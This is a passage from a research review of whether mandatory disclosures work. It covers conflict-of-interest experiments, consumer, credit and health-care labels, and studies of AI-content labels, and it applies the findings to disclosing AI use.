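In these experiments, disclosure did not significantly change how often advisers recommended die B, perhaps because most already did and a choice between two dice leaves no room to exaggerate. But there was a hint of moral licensing. When the chooser picked die B, the adviser could privately roll either die. Only 33% of advisers with a secret conflict took the better die for themselves, compared with 62% of those who had disclosed. Those with a secret conflict may have been trying to convince themselves that their advice had been sound. The second experiment showed a similar but smaller gap, which was not significant.

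### When disclosure improved the advice

In all of these experiments, the researchers imposed the conflict of interest, and advisers could not avoid it. Real advisers often can, for example when a doctor refuses to meet a drug company's sales representative. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested what happens when advisers can refuse the conflict.

Their game used a grid of 900 dots, some filled and some clear. Advisers knew how many were filled. Recipients saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 if they guessed the number of filled dots to within 10. In the first experiment, every adviser earned more if the recipient guessed too high, and disclosure backfired as it had with the coins. Advisers overstated the number by 29 dots on average without disclosure and by 92 with it.

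In the second experiment, advisers could choose to be paid for an accurate guess instead. Without disclosure, 63% took the conflicted pay scheme. When they knew that the recipient would find out, only 33% did. The share of recipients who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%. A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, gave similar results:

| | No disclosure | Mandatory disclosure | Adviser decides whether to disclose |
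|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 39% | 16% | 24% |
| Recipients who guessed correctly | 30% | 51% | 52% |
| Recipients' average pay | $1.49 | $2.53 | $2.59 |

Sah and Loewenstein emphasize that disclosure deterred advisers from accepting conflicts, but judging by their figures, it also seems to have reduced underreliance by helping recipients recognize honest advice. If recipients had reacted to each kind of adviser as they did without disclosure, the drop in conflicts would have raised their average pay only to about $1.86. Nearly all the rest of the gain went to recipients whose advisers had refused the conflict. These advisers gave almost perfectly accurate advice with or without disclosure, yet their recipients earned $2.93 on average when they knew the advice was honest and $2.11 when they didn't, presumably because more of them followed it.

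Mandatory disclosure did much less for people who still got a conflicted adviser. In the third experiment, they earned 36 cents with it and 52 cents without it. They did better with disclosure in the second experiment, but both comparisons involve fewer than 50 people.

A second opinion can also help. In the last study of the 2011 paper, people who saw only advice from an adviser with a conflict took it more or less at face value, whether or not the adviser disclosed the conflict. They gave it less weight when they also saw advice from an adviser without one. Loewenstein and colleagues say conditions had to be close to perfect. The biased advice had to be obviously biased, people had to know both advisers' incentives, and the two opinions had to arrive together.

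It is less clear whether penalties and reputation fix the problem. Sah and colleagues cite work by Church and Kuang, who found that disclosure can reduce bias when clients can punish advisers, and by Koch and Schmidt, who found the same when reputation matters and the same people deal with each other repeatedly. In the house experiment, however, four rounds with the same partner did not protect the estimators. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the encouraging results would hold outside the laboratory. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Patients would not see this in a doctor who has convinced herself that the sponsor's drug is best.

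Most of these experiments gave conflicted advisers a reason to give bad advice, so they can't show whether people also reject good advice from an adviser who discloses. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) looked at that case. According to a summary in *‘You feel like you’ve been duped’*, a British study of how health professionals declare their interests, disclosure lowered trust even when the adviser's interests matched the client's and the advice was good. The exception was a doctor who advised against a test that would have earned a fee. Disclosure increased trust in that doctor, as it should have, because the advice went against the doctor's own interest.

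### Patients and peer reviewers

Outside the laboratory, disclosure usually changes very little. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial with 1,903 patients at a large American hospital. All had appointments with doctors who had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. Some patients' reminder letters disclosed these payments, with or without an explanation of the risks or benefits of such ties, while the other patients' letters didn't mention them.

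Patients who got the disclosure were no more likely to cancel or miss the appointment. Among the 867 who attended and answered a survey, the disclosure improved knowledge of their doctors' financial ties but did not significantly change trust in the doctor or the hospital. The explanations made no difference either. Keeping an appointment is a crude measure of reliance, since a wary patient can attend and then question the prescription. But the letter didn't tell patients what to do if they were suspicious, and finding another specialist is a lot of trouble over a payment that may not have affected anything.

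*‘You feel like you’ve been duped’* reports a more worrying result from an earlier American trial of mailed disclosure letters. Patients who received them felt more confident that they could judge how conflicts might affect their care. Their overall trust didn't change, but about a fifth of those who remembered the letter three months later said they trusted their doctor more, possibly because they took the payments as a sign of expertise.

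Patients might ignore a disclosure because they lack the training to use it, but peer reviewers, the researchers who assess papers for journals, have that training. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts over more than three years. The trial randomly assigned reviewers either to receive the authors' full conflict declarations or not to receive them. Reviewers scored each paper's overall quality from 1 to 5, then said what score they would have given in the other group.

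The Chinese science news site 科学网 (2019) reported that papers averaged 2.70 without the declarations and 2.74 with them. Among papers whose authors had a conflict, the averages were 2.85 and 2.96, so reviewers who knew about the conflict, if anything, rated these papers slightly more favorably. Neither difference was significant. The reviewers said that conflicts of interest were important and that they could correct for them, but when they imagined being in the other group, their average score moved only from 2.69 to 2.67.

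The reviewers may have been right not to react. A reviewer who has read the methods closely may learn nothing more from the funding, just as a judge who looks up every citation learns nothing more from an AI statement. But that doesn't fit well with the reviewers' own belief that conflicts matter. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don’t Affect Peer Review* (2019), from the university of one of the researchers, suggests a simpler explanation: nobody had given reviewers clear guidelines on what to do with the information. The declaration doesn't help a reviewer decide whether to take half a point off a paper because a drug company paid for it, or ask to see the raw data.

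### Publishing payments to doctors

Several American states, and later the federal government, have required public reporting of what drug and device companies pay doctors. These laws could work even if no patients read the figures, because doctors might turn down payments they didn't want made public, as most of the advisers in the dot experiments did.

The evidence that Deck and Tracy review in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* is mixed. Guo and Sriram (2017) found that a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. If the law had only stopped doctors from favoring their sponsors' brands, we would expect patients to have switched to generics. Instead, some patients may have gone without a drug they needed, or doctors may have been overprescribing all three kinds before the law. A count of prescriptions can't show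 which happened, just as a count of rejected citations can't show whether the clerk rejected the right ones.

The federal law, which Congress passed in 2010, had little effect on the average payment, but companies paid more money to fewer doctors. Chen and colleagues (2019) compared states and found that, where the law required public posting, payments fell for doctors who accepted less than $100 and rose for those who accepted more. That is nearly the reverse of what Sah and Loewenstein had hoped. They called disclosure "self-calibrating", because a free vacation should embarrass a doctor far more than a free pen. It seems that disclosure did discourage doctors from taking the pens, while those with larger deals carried on. (They also cite a more encouraging case from the District of Columbia, where drug companies' marketing spending trended downward from 2007 to 2010 after disclosure became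 mandatory.)

The federal database, Open Payments, may also have made people slightly less trusting of doctors in general. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* compared people in states where this information was new with people in Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont, which already had disclosure laws. Trust in the medical profession fell by 0.35 points more in the first group, from an average of 15.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.58. The decline is small, and the comparison group had only 144 people. The measure covered trust in the whole profession, including doctors who never took any money, and patients would have had to look up their own doctor to find out whether he or she had been paid.

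### From conflicts of interest to AI use

A conflict of interest has a direction. If an adviser gains from high guesses, the estimator should guess lower, and the only difficulty is how much lower. AI use has no such direction. A judge who learns that a lawyer drafted a brief with AI can't correct the twelve citations by shifting them all one way, and trusting each of them a little less would repeat the mistake of the randomly suspicious clerk. But the judge can do something that the estimators couldn't, which is look up the answer. The failure of people to discount advice properly is therefore weaker evidence against AI disclosure where checking is quick, and stronger evidence where the reader can only adjust by feel. (When a company uses AI to push its own products, the reader faces an ordinary conflict of interest, and the evidence above applies directly.)

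Strategic exaggeration is only partly a concern with AI disclosure. A lawyer's plan to disclose using an AI tool doesn't make the tool invent more cases. But a seller might still react to the rule, for example by asking for a more glowing product description to offset the AI label.

Moral licensing is the bigger concern, because it only requires a person to feel that disclosure has fulfilled their duty. A lawyer who has told the court about using AI may feel that finding invented cases is now the judge's job. The conflict experiments make this plausible, but they measured deliberate exaggeration, and carelessness may not follow the same pattern. In the second dot experiment, having to disclose a conflict did not make advice more biased when advisers had chosen the conflict themselves. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people feel licensed mainly when they could not have avoided the situation.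 If so, the effect might be weaker for a lawyer who chose to use AI than for an employee whose firm requires it. Under California's SB 574, lawyers must verify AI output as well as disclose it, so they at least have no legal excuse for failing to check.

The pressure to comply depends on having someone to disappoint, so a person scrolling past a labeled video wouldn't feel it. But a junior lawyer whose boss hands over a memo marked "drafted with AI" might well hesitate to check the citations, because checking would imply that the boss hadn't. The die-roll experiments suggest it would help if the firm's document system supplied the label and the junior lawyer could check the memo alone, although those experiments involved neither AI nor a boss.

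The deterrent effect in *Nothing to Declare* would be the most worth copying, and the EU's AI Act already has something like it, because it exempts AI text that an editor has reviewed. If publishers respond by hiring fact-checkers, readers will benefit even if they never notice a label. But publishers could also give up AI tools that were making their articles more accurate, or keep using the tools without disclosing it. Unlike publishers, the advisers in the dot experiments could not hide a conflict when disclosure was mandatory, and when it was voluntary, the recipient still learned that the adviser had declined to disclose.

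## Which consumer, credit and health-care disclosures changed behavior?

Governments have long required disclosures about food, loans, restaurants and hospitals, and researchers have measured their effects on people's choices. In the studies described below, a few disclosures worked well, several had small effects, and two did harm. Most of them describe a product rather than an adviser's motives, so they resemble AI labels more closely than the conflict-of-interest rules do.

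Disclosure can lead recipients to choose differently, as when a diner sees a bad hygiene grade in a restaurant's window and eats next door. It can also lead disclosers to improve what they offer. In 2016, Chile began requiring black warning labels on packaged foods high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories, and some manufacturers changed their recipes to avoid the labels. As a result, a parent who never looks at the box may still buy a less sugary cereal. Disclosure had the same kind of effect on the advisers in the dot experiments who turned down conflicts of interest.

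The second route can achieve much more than the first because it doesn't need many readers. A manufacturer only has to believe that enough customers will notice. But a company may find a way to improve what it has to disclose without improving the product.

### Calorie counts and green labels

The evidence on calorie labels is unusually good. Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2025), in *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol*, reviewed 25 studies for Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews of health research. Most of the studies took place in real restaurants, cafeterias and supermarkets. In the 16 randomized studies of what people selected, with 9,850 participants, labels reduced the calories selected by an average of 1.8%, or 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal. The reviewers have high confidence in this result but much less in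 their estimate that people ate 35 fewer calories, which comes mostly from short laboratory studies.

Eleven fewer calories a meal could still matter across a whole population, and the labels cost little. The review did not assess whether restaurants changed their recipes in response to the labels, so the full effect could be larger.

Neither an average nor the Massachusetts prescription count can show whether the right people changed their behavior. But most people who read a calorie count at least know whether more or less is supposed to be better for them, unlike readers of an AI label.

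Research on environmental labels shows how easily published studies can exaggerate an effect. *A meta-analysis of the real-world impact of sustainability labeling on consumer choices* pooled 49 studies with 150,221 participants, all of which measured what people did rather than what they said they would do. It reports effects as d, the difference between the averages with and without labels, measured in standard deviations. It then corrects for publication bias, which arises because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that don't.

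| Setting | Effect before correction (d) | Effect after correction (d) | 95% confidence interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.22 |
| Online | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Offline | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.07 to 0.16 |

The correction cuts the overall effect by about half, from a d of 0.25 to 0.13. If choices follow a bell curve, a random shopper who saw labels would choose more sustainably than one who didn't about 57% of the time at 0.25 and 54% at 0.13, where 50% would mean no effect. Offline, the figure is 51%, and the true effect could easily be zero.

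Physical shops are full of price tags and promotions that compete for attention, according to Green Queen's *Eco-Labels Aren't As Effective As We Think*. As an example of the second route, the same article cites My Emissions, a carbon-labeling company, which says emissions regularly fall by more than 10% when it shares its data with chefs and recipe developers, who then change the dishes. The company sells this service, so its figure isn't independent evidence, but the explanation is plausible because a chef makes one decision for hundreds of diners and has time to study the numbers.

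These results suggest that studies of AI labels may overstate the labels' effects, since researchers have tested many of them in online surveys. Survey participants have little to look at besides the label and the post, and journals may be less likely to publish a study if the label had no effect.

### What a loan costs

Credit disclosures have a clearer purpose than food labels, because nearly everyone wants to pay less for the same loan. In the United States, a payday loan is a small loan due on the borrower's next payday, typically with a fee of $15 to $17 per $100 borrowed. Many borrowers can't repay on time and pay the fee again. The law already required lenders to disclose the annual percentage rate (APR), which is usually well over 400%, but the figure meant little to many customers.

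Bertrand and Morse (2011), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, tested whether better information would help payday borrowers. They persuaded a large national lender to change the envelopes in which 77 of its stores handed over the cash. Each day, a store used either the ordinary envelope or one with an added message, in random order. Staff asked 6,538 borrowers to take part, and 1,441 agreed.

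One message compared the fees for borrowing $300 for three months, $270 from a payday lender and $15 on a credit card. Another compared annual rates, 443% for a payday loan and 16% for a credit card. The third showed how many times people typically renew a payday loan before they pay it off.

| Message on the envelope | Fall in average amount borrowed per pay cycle | Percentage fall |
|---|---|---|
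| Fees added up in dollars | $55 | 23% |
| Annual rates compared | $38 | 16% |
| How often people renew | $28 | 12% |

Over about four months, borrowers with ordinary envelopes took a loan in 54% of pay cycles. The dollar message reduced that by 5.9 percentage points, or 11%. It was the only one of the three messages whose effect on the likelihood of borrowing was statistically significant in every version of the analysis, though the differences among the messages could be due to chance. Some borrowers also received a savings planner, which had no effect.

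Bertrand and Morse also surveyed 185 of the participants by phone, and their answers suggest why the existing disclosure hadn't helped. About half said they didn't know the APR on a typical payday loan. Many of the others said it was about 15%, apparently because they had confused the annual rate with the two-week fee. With the dollar message, borrowers didn't have to do the multiplication themselves.

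The researchers saw only one lender's records, so some borrowers may have gone to a competitor. However, the effect was just as large in areas with few or no competing stores, although only a few hundred borrowers lived there. Some people who skipped a loan may also have needed it, for example to repair the car they drove to work. The trial shows that borrowers used the information, but not how many were better off.

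A much larger test of disclosing costs in dollars had a disappointing result. Since February 2010, American credit card statements have had to show how long it will take to clear the balance with only minimum payments, the total cost of doing so, and the monthly payment that would clear the balance in 36 months. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) used data on 160 million accounts to compare consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law did not cover.

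The share of account holders who paid enough to clear their balance in 36 months rose by 0.4 percentage points, from a base of 5.3%. Overall payments didn't detectably change. Agarwal and colleagues couldn't tell whether people who switched to the 36-month amount would otherwise have paid less or more. Some may have cut their payments because the 36-month figure looked like a recommendation, much as students' estimates moved toward the numbers they saw in the anchoring experiment. At most, the disclosure saved customers about $57 million a year in interest.

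The same law restricted fees. For example, it barred banks from charging a fee for exceeding a credit limit unless the customer had agreed to such fees in advance. The fee limits saved customers about $11.9 billion a year, roughly 200 times as much as the disclosure could have saved, and banks did not detectably raise interest rates to compensate. The comparison isn't entirely fair to disclosure because the two measures addressed different costs, but passing only the disclosure would have missed nearly all the savings.

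Disclosing costs in dollars changed behavior in payday stores but barely did on credit card statements. One explanation is that credit card customers didn't see the disclosure. Many banks put it only on the monthly statement, so people who managed their accounts online had to open a PDF to find it. Another is that people who make minimum payments may have no money to pay more, however well they understand the cost. The payday borrowers were also volunteers who had just signed up for a research project, which may have made them more attentive than ordinary customers.

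### What the broker earns

Borrowers can be worse off when a disclosure draws their attention to the wrong number. In 2002, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed requiring mortgage brokers to disclose what lenders paid them. Lenders often paid brokers extra for arranging a loan at a higher interest rate, and the department worried that brokers were keeping this money without their customers' knowledge. A bank lending directly to customers could make just as much from the same loan but would not have had to disclose anything.

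In *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) economists Lacko and Pappalardo (2004) tested the idea before it became law. They showed about 500 recent mortgage customers the costs of two hypothetical loans and asked which was cheaper and which they would choose. The broker's loan was cheaper in one comparison, and the loans cost the same in the other. Two groups saw only the costs, and three groups also saw one of three versions of the disclosure about the broker's pay.

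| | Costs only | Costs and broker's pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Broker's loan cheaper** | | |
| Identified the cheaper loan | about 90% | 63–72% |
| Chose the cheaper loan | 85–94% | 60–70% |
| Chose the more expensive loan | 0–3% | 16–27% |
| **Loans cost the same** | | |
| Recognized that they cost the same | 95–99% | 49–57% |
| Said they would take either | 78–83% | 25–30% |

Without the extra disclosure, people were very good at choosing the cheaper loan. With it, the share who chose that loan fell by 16 to 29 percentage points, depending on the version. When the loans cost the same, most people who chose a loan picked the direct lender's. This is a form of underreliance.

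The forms were simpler than real ones, which made people more likely to read the disclosure. In an actual mortgage application, many would have missed it and so avoided the harm. Lacko and Pappalardo present their results as the effect on people who read the disclosure. This is an awkward defense of the rule, since the department presumably wanted people to read the disclosure.

The experiment resembles AI labeling in two ways. The disclosure of the broker's pay was accurate and sounded important, but it was no use to a borrower who already knew what each loan cost. Also, only one of the two sellers had to disclose its earnings, so the other looked better by comparison. If two product descriptions are equally accurate and only one carries an AI label, shoppers may make the same mistake. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two features, because no group saw both sellers' earnings.

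The Federal Trade Commission, however, said a later study showed that better mortgage disclosures "can significantly help consumers recognize loan costs". For that study, *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, Lacko and Pappalardo (2007) interviewed 36 recent mortgage customers in depth and tested existing and prototype forms on more than 800.

### Grades in restaurant windows

Supporters of mandatory disclosure have long cited Los Angeles County's restaurant grades as a favorite success story. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but customers hadn't seen the results. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month, the county voted to require restaurants to display the result of their latest health inspection as a letter grade.

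In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) reported that restaurant hygiene grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score, but afterward restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B. They also found that the grades reduced hospital admissions for food-related illness by about 20%.

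The drop in illness was the most important finding. Inspection scores could have risen because restaurants became cleaner or because inspectors became reluctant to give a grade that would hurt a business, but fewer sick people would suggest that kitchens had improved. Jin and Leslie also argued that customers' move to cleaner restaurants could not fully explain the drop in illness, so better hygiene within restaurants must have contributed.

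Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the drop in illness after Los Angeles began grading restaurants was probably a coincidence. They had assumed the Los Angeles result was correct when they were planning a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. But when they extended the hospital data from five years to 26, they saw that a huge salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before grading began. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked around 1994 and were already falling when the first grades were posted.

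Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, much of which had escaped the worst of the outbreak. Ho and colleagues applied the same method to other Southern California counties and found nearly identical "effects" in places that had not changed their grading policy. The original analysis also assumed that, outside Los Angeles, admissions for food-related illness and for other digestive problems followed the same trend. With Southern California as the comparison, dropping this assumption changed the estimate from a fall of about 24% to a rise of about 2%, which is effectively zero.

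Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, a reply with the same main title. They agreed that the fall was large compared with central and Northern California but not significant compared with the rest of the south. They suggested that the grades might have had benefits beyond Los Angeles, which could happen if, say, restaurant chains cleaned up all their branches at once. But this explanation requires kitchens in neighboring counties to have improved almost as much as those that had to display a grade, and the outbreak explains the same pattern more simply.

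Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings, so the evidence that customers responded to the grades still stands. But there is no good evidence that fewer people got sick, so it is hard to know how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens. The Transparency Policy Project, which is generally favorable to the grades, acknowledges some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time. It also cites findings of grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York.

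A more recent experiment with hygiene scores shows how much their placement matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project that put San Francisco's existing scores on the review website Yelp, where people were deciding where to eat. After the scores were posted, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to those with higher scores. A prominent alert on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that had received an alert were also less likely to get a second one, so disclosure seems to have changed the behavior of both diners and restaurants.

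### Surgeons' death rates

Hospitals might respond to a grade by improving their care, just as restaurants can respond by cleaning the kitchen, but hospitals can also choose their patients. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 fairly healthy people, of whom 2% die, and 20 very sick people, of whom 10% die. The overall death rate is 3.6%. If the surgeon turns away the 20 sickest patients, the rate falls to 2%, even though the surgeon's skill hasn't changed.

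New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s, first by hospital and soon by surgeon. Both states adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were, but an adjustment can include only what a database records, and a surgeon who examines the patient knows more. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) cites a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

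Dranove and colleagues compared the two states with the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994, using records on elderly Americans who had a heart attack or a bypass operation. The heart attack patients were essential because doctors can decide whom to operate on but have little control over who arrives with a heart attack. By following this group, the researchers could see what happened to patients surgeons turned away as well as those they accepted.

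Bypass patients in the two states were about 4% to 5% healthier than earlier bypass patients, judging by their hospital use in the previous year, while heart attack patients were no healthier. The number of bypass operations rose, but only among less severely ill patients. Sicker patients were also less likely to get angioplasty, an alternative to bypass surgery, which suggests that some hospitals were avoiding them for other treatments too.

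Among the sicker heart attack patients, the share who were readmitted with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4%. The share who had another heart attack rose by about half a point, from 5.5%. Healthier patients benefited slightly. Hospital spending rose for both groups. The researchers concluded that, at least in the short run, the report cards had done more harm than good.

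The report cards did have one of their intended effects, as more of the severely ill heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better equipped to treat them. Hospitals may also have improved their care after the study ended, since some were anecdotally reported to be trying. But earlier studies that reported New York's falling death rate as a success had mostly covered only people who had surgery, so they didn't show what happened to patients who didn't have it.

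A study of AI disclosure could make the same error. If a court counted mistakes only in filings that disclosed AI use, the count would fall whether lawyers became more careful or the careless ones stopped disclosing.

### The case against mandated disclosure

The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think failures like these are typical. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that most people don't want to study every choice they face and often lack the background to understand what they read. People might manage a single form, but each new one competes with all the others for their attention. Simplifying the forms doesn't solve the problem because the decisions themselves are complicated. Lawmakers keep adding disclosure requirements anyway because the requirements cost the government little and almost nobody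 objects to them.

The credit card results support much of this argument. Hardly anyone responded to the new box on the statement, but a direct limit on fees worked well. Accumulation is also a concern for AI labels, because the hundredth label a person sees in a day probably gets less attention than the first, and experiments usually test only the first few.

The payday trial is harder for the skeptics to explain. Borrowers faced a complicated decision, and many didn't understand the official disclosure they already had. A one-sentence calculation on an envelope still reduced their borrowing. Those without a college education responded more strongly than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if disclosures helped only sophisticated readers.

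Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil defend disclosures of this kind, which they call "targeted transparency", in *Full Disclosure* (2007). The idea is to give people simple, standardized, comparable facts when they are making a decision. If enough people change their choices, companies will notice and improve. On this view, most disclosures fail because lawmakers design them badly, so the failures don't show that people can't use information.

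Their model example was the Los Angeles restaurant grades, whose health benefits have not held up. This matters because, according to Ho and colleagues, nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have adopted restaurant grading since 2003, and officials or commentators cited the 20% figure in 61% of the policy debates the researchers identified. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once accepted the grades as a successful simplification, though they later doubted the fall in illness. The payday trial and the Yelp project still support the general theory, but they measured what people chose, not whether they ended up better off.

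Leslie, one of the researchers behind the original restaurant study, also pointed out in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2005) that a single grade works less well when people want different things. All diners want to avoid food poisoning, but one customer may want the cheapest health plan and another the best care at any price. He also warned that health plans might change their behavior to get the best grade, even if the criteria were not ideal for them.

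People disagree more about AI use than about food poisoning. Someone who objects to AI art on principle can act on the label alone, as a vegetarian does with a food label, but someone who only wants to know whether a news photograph is genuine needs more information.

### Five conditions for success

The successes and failures suggest five conditions. No study has varied all five, and some of the explanations behind them are guesses. Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee a large effect, since calorie labels meet most of them and changed the average meal by 1.8%. But the disclosures that did harm all clearly failed to meet at least one.

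| Condition | Example | Does a bare "AI was used" label meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| It measures something that matters to the decision | Loan costs helped borrowers, but the broker's pay misled them | Only weakly, if the reader cares about accuracy. It does if the reader cares about origin. |
| It covers all the options in the same way | Every inspected restaurant got a grade, but only brokers would have had to disclose their pay | No. Human work gets no rating, and light and heavy AI use can get the same label. |
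| It arrives at the moment of choice, in terms people can use | Payday fees in dollars and hygiene scores on Yelp | Partly. It can appear on the item itself, but it doesn't give the chance of an error. |
| People can easily act on it | A diner can go next door, but a borrower without spare cash can't repay faster | Sometimes. A judge can look up a case, but a viewer often can't check a video. |
| Improving the product is the easiest way to improve the disclosure | Chilean manufacturers cut sugar, but surgeons could turn away sick patients | Usually not. Removing every error leaves the label in place. |

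A label that says only that AI was used therefore doesn't reliably meet any of the conditions for readers who want to know what is accurate. A disclosure that made checking easier, such as one with links to every cited case, could do better.

The last condition is the hardest for an AI label to meet. A company whose AI-written product description is accurate must display the same label as a competitor whose description is full of mistakes. If the label drives customers away, the company can remove it by giving up AI or hiding its use, but not by checking the description more carefully. The EU's exemption for text that an editor has reviewed avoids this problem.

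## Do AI labels help people tell good content from bad?

Experiments on AI labels seem to contradict each other, partly because researchers have measured different things. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on how social media platforms label AI content under EU law, cites one group of studies in which labels informed people or helped against misinformation, and another that raised doubts about whether labels work. Two studies appear in both groups, including *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, the experiment with social media images, in which labels helped people reject some false claims but also made them doubt some true ones.

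A label might make a message less persuasive, make it seem less accurate, or lead people to look up where it came from. Whether any of these changes is an improvement depends on whether the message was right. To test whether a label improves judgment, researchers have to show people both true and false items, with and without the label. If the label helps people tell true from false, the gap between their ratings of the two will widen, rather than both ratings falling by the same amount.

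### Persuasion

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans to rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message arguing for it. Few people had firm views about the four policies, which included paying college athletes and allowing drug imports, so there was plenty of room for persuasion. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote all the messages. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

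The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. About 92% of the people who saw an author label believed it, but the AI label made almost no difference to persuasion. Messages with it were 0.11 points more persuasive than unlabeled ones (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label probably removed less than a fifth of the messages' effect, if any. Messages with the AI label were 1.04 points less persuasive than those with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance. The labels also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Older participants, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one, by about three points.

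It would be easy to read this as a failure of labeling, but the researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages, so participants had no false claims to reject. If the label had halved the messages' effect, people might just have been discounting sound arguments. The result matters more to lawmakers who hope that labels will blunt AI propaganda. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), a policy brief on the same experiment, concludes that labels may be insufficient on their own and suggests media literacy education and limiting the spread of AI content. (The word "expert" may also have made this label more flattering than the ones platforms use.)

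### Perceived accuracy

Labels more often affect how accurate content seems. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested this on 3,861 British adults. The participants came from a panel that recruits people by randomly sampling addresses, so the results should apply better to the general public than those of most label experiments, which use volunteers from online survey sites.

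All participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated the report. This label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the scale's range. The label also made people less interested in learning about the policy but didn't significantly change their support for it or their general concern about misinformation.

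The discount was smaller among participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. The experiment ran in mid-2024, when about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about the technology. Some of the discount may therefore have come from wariness of something unfamiliar, in which case it might be smaller today.

One comparison in this experiment comes close to testing judgment. Some participants read a one-sided article that mentioned only the benefits of a basic income, and others read a balanced one that also covered the costs. If the label had encouraged critical reading, the discount should have been larger for the one-sided article, but Wang and colleagues found no significant difference. The experiment can't show whether the discount was deserved, because each person saw a single article and the researchers didn't vary the articles' accuracy.

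People also form opinions about AI use when there is no label. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) gave 69 readers with machine-learning expertise summaries of research papers. Researchers wrote some, a language model wrote others, and the rest were researchers' summaries that the model had edited. The readers couldn't reliably tell which was which, but their guesses still influenced how they rated the summaries' clarity and credibility. They rated the edited summaries highest. A label would at least replace these unreliable guesses with a fact. However, the experiment measured how good the summaries seemed to readers, not whether they could spot one that misrepresented its paper.

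### The same discount for true and false

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two early experiments that included both true and false headlines, with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first experiment, AI labels lowered people's ratings of headlines by 2.66 percentage points, whether the headline was true or false and whether AI or a person had written it. Labels marking a headline as false lowered ratings by 9.33 points.

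In the second experiment, the researchers examined why the label lowered ratings. People assumed that "AI-generated" meant AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article without supervision. When the researchers explained that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft, the label no longer lowered ratings. So the lower ratings depended on how people assumed AI had been used, which the label didn't specify.

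Warnings about deepfake videos seem to work the same way. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* reports two studies in which such warnings made people more suspicious of the videos they watched, whether or not the videos were deepfakes.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* is itself the most careful test of discrimination among these experiments. Its 1,354 participants, about half from the United States and half from the EU, each judged 24 posts. Half of the claims were true, and half of the images in each set were AI-made. The researchers considered three ways in which labels might work:

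- Seeing labels around might make people think harder about every post.
- A label might make them think harder about the post that carried it.
- People might simply treat the label as a sign that the claim was false.

The results fit only the third. People rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1% when it wasn't. But labels also made people less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images.

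Labels lowered the average d′, a measure of how well participants told good content from bad, from 0.47 to 0.41. The difference is only just statistically significant, and for an unbiased reader it would mean about one more mistake in every 100 judgments. The labels clearly didn't help, but the difference is too slight to show that they did real harm. About three-quarters of the participants in the groups with labels still wanted to see them on real platforms.

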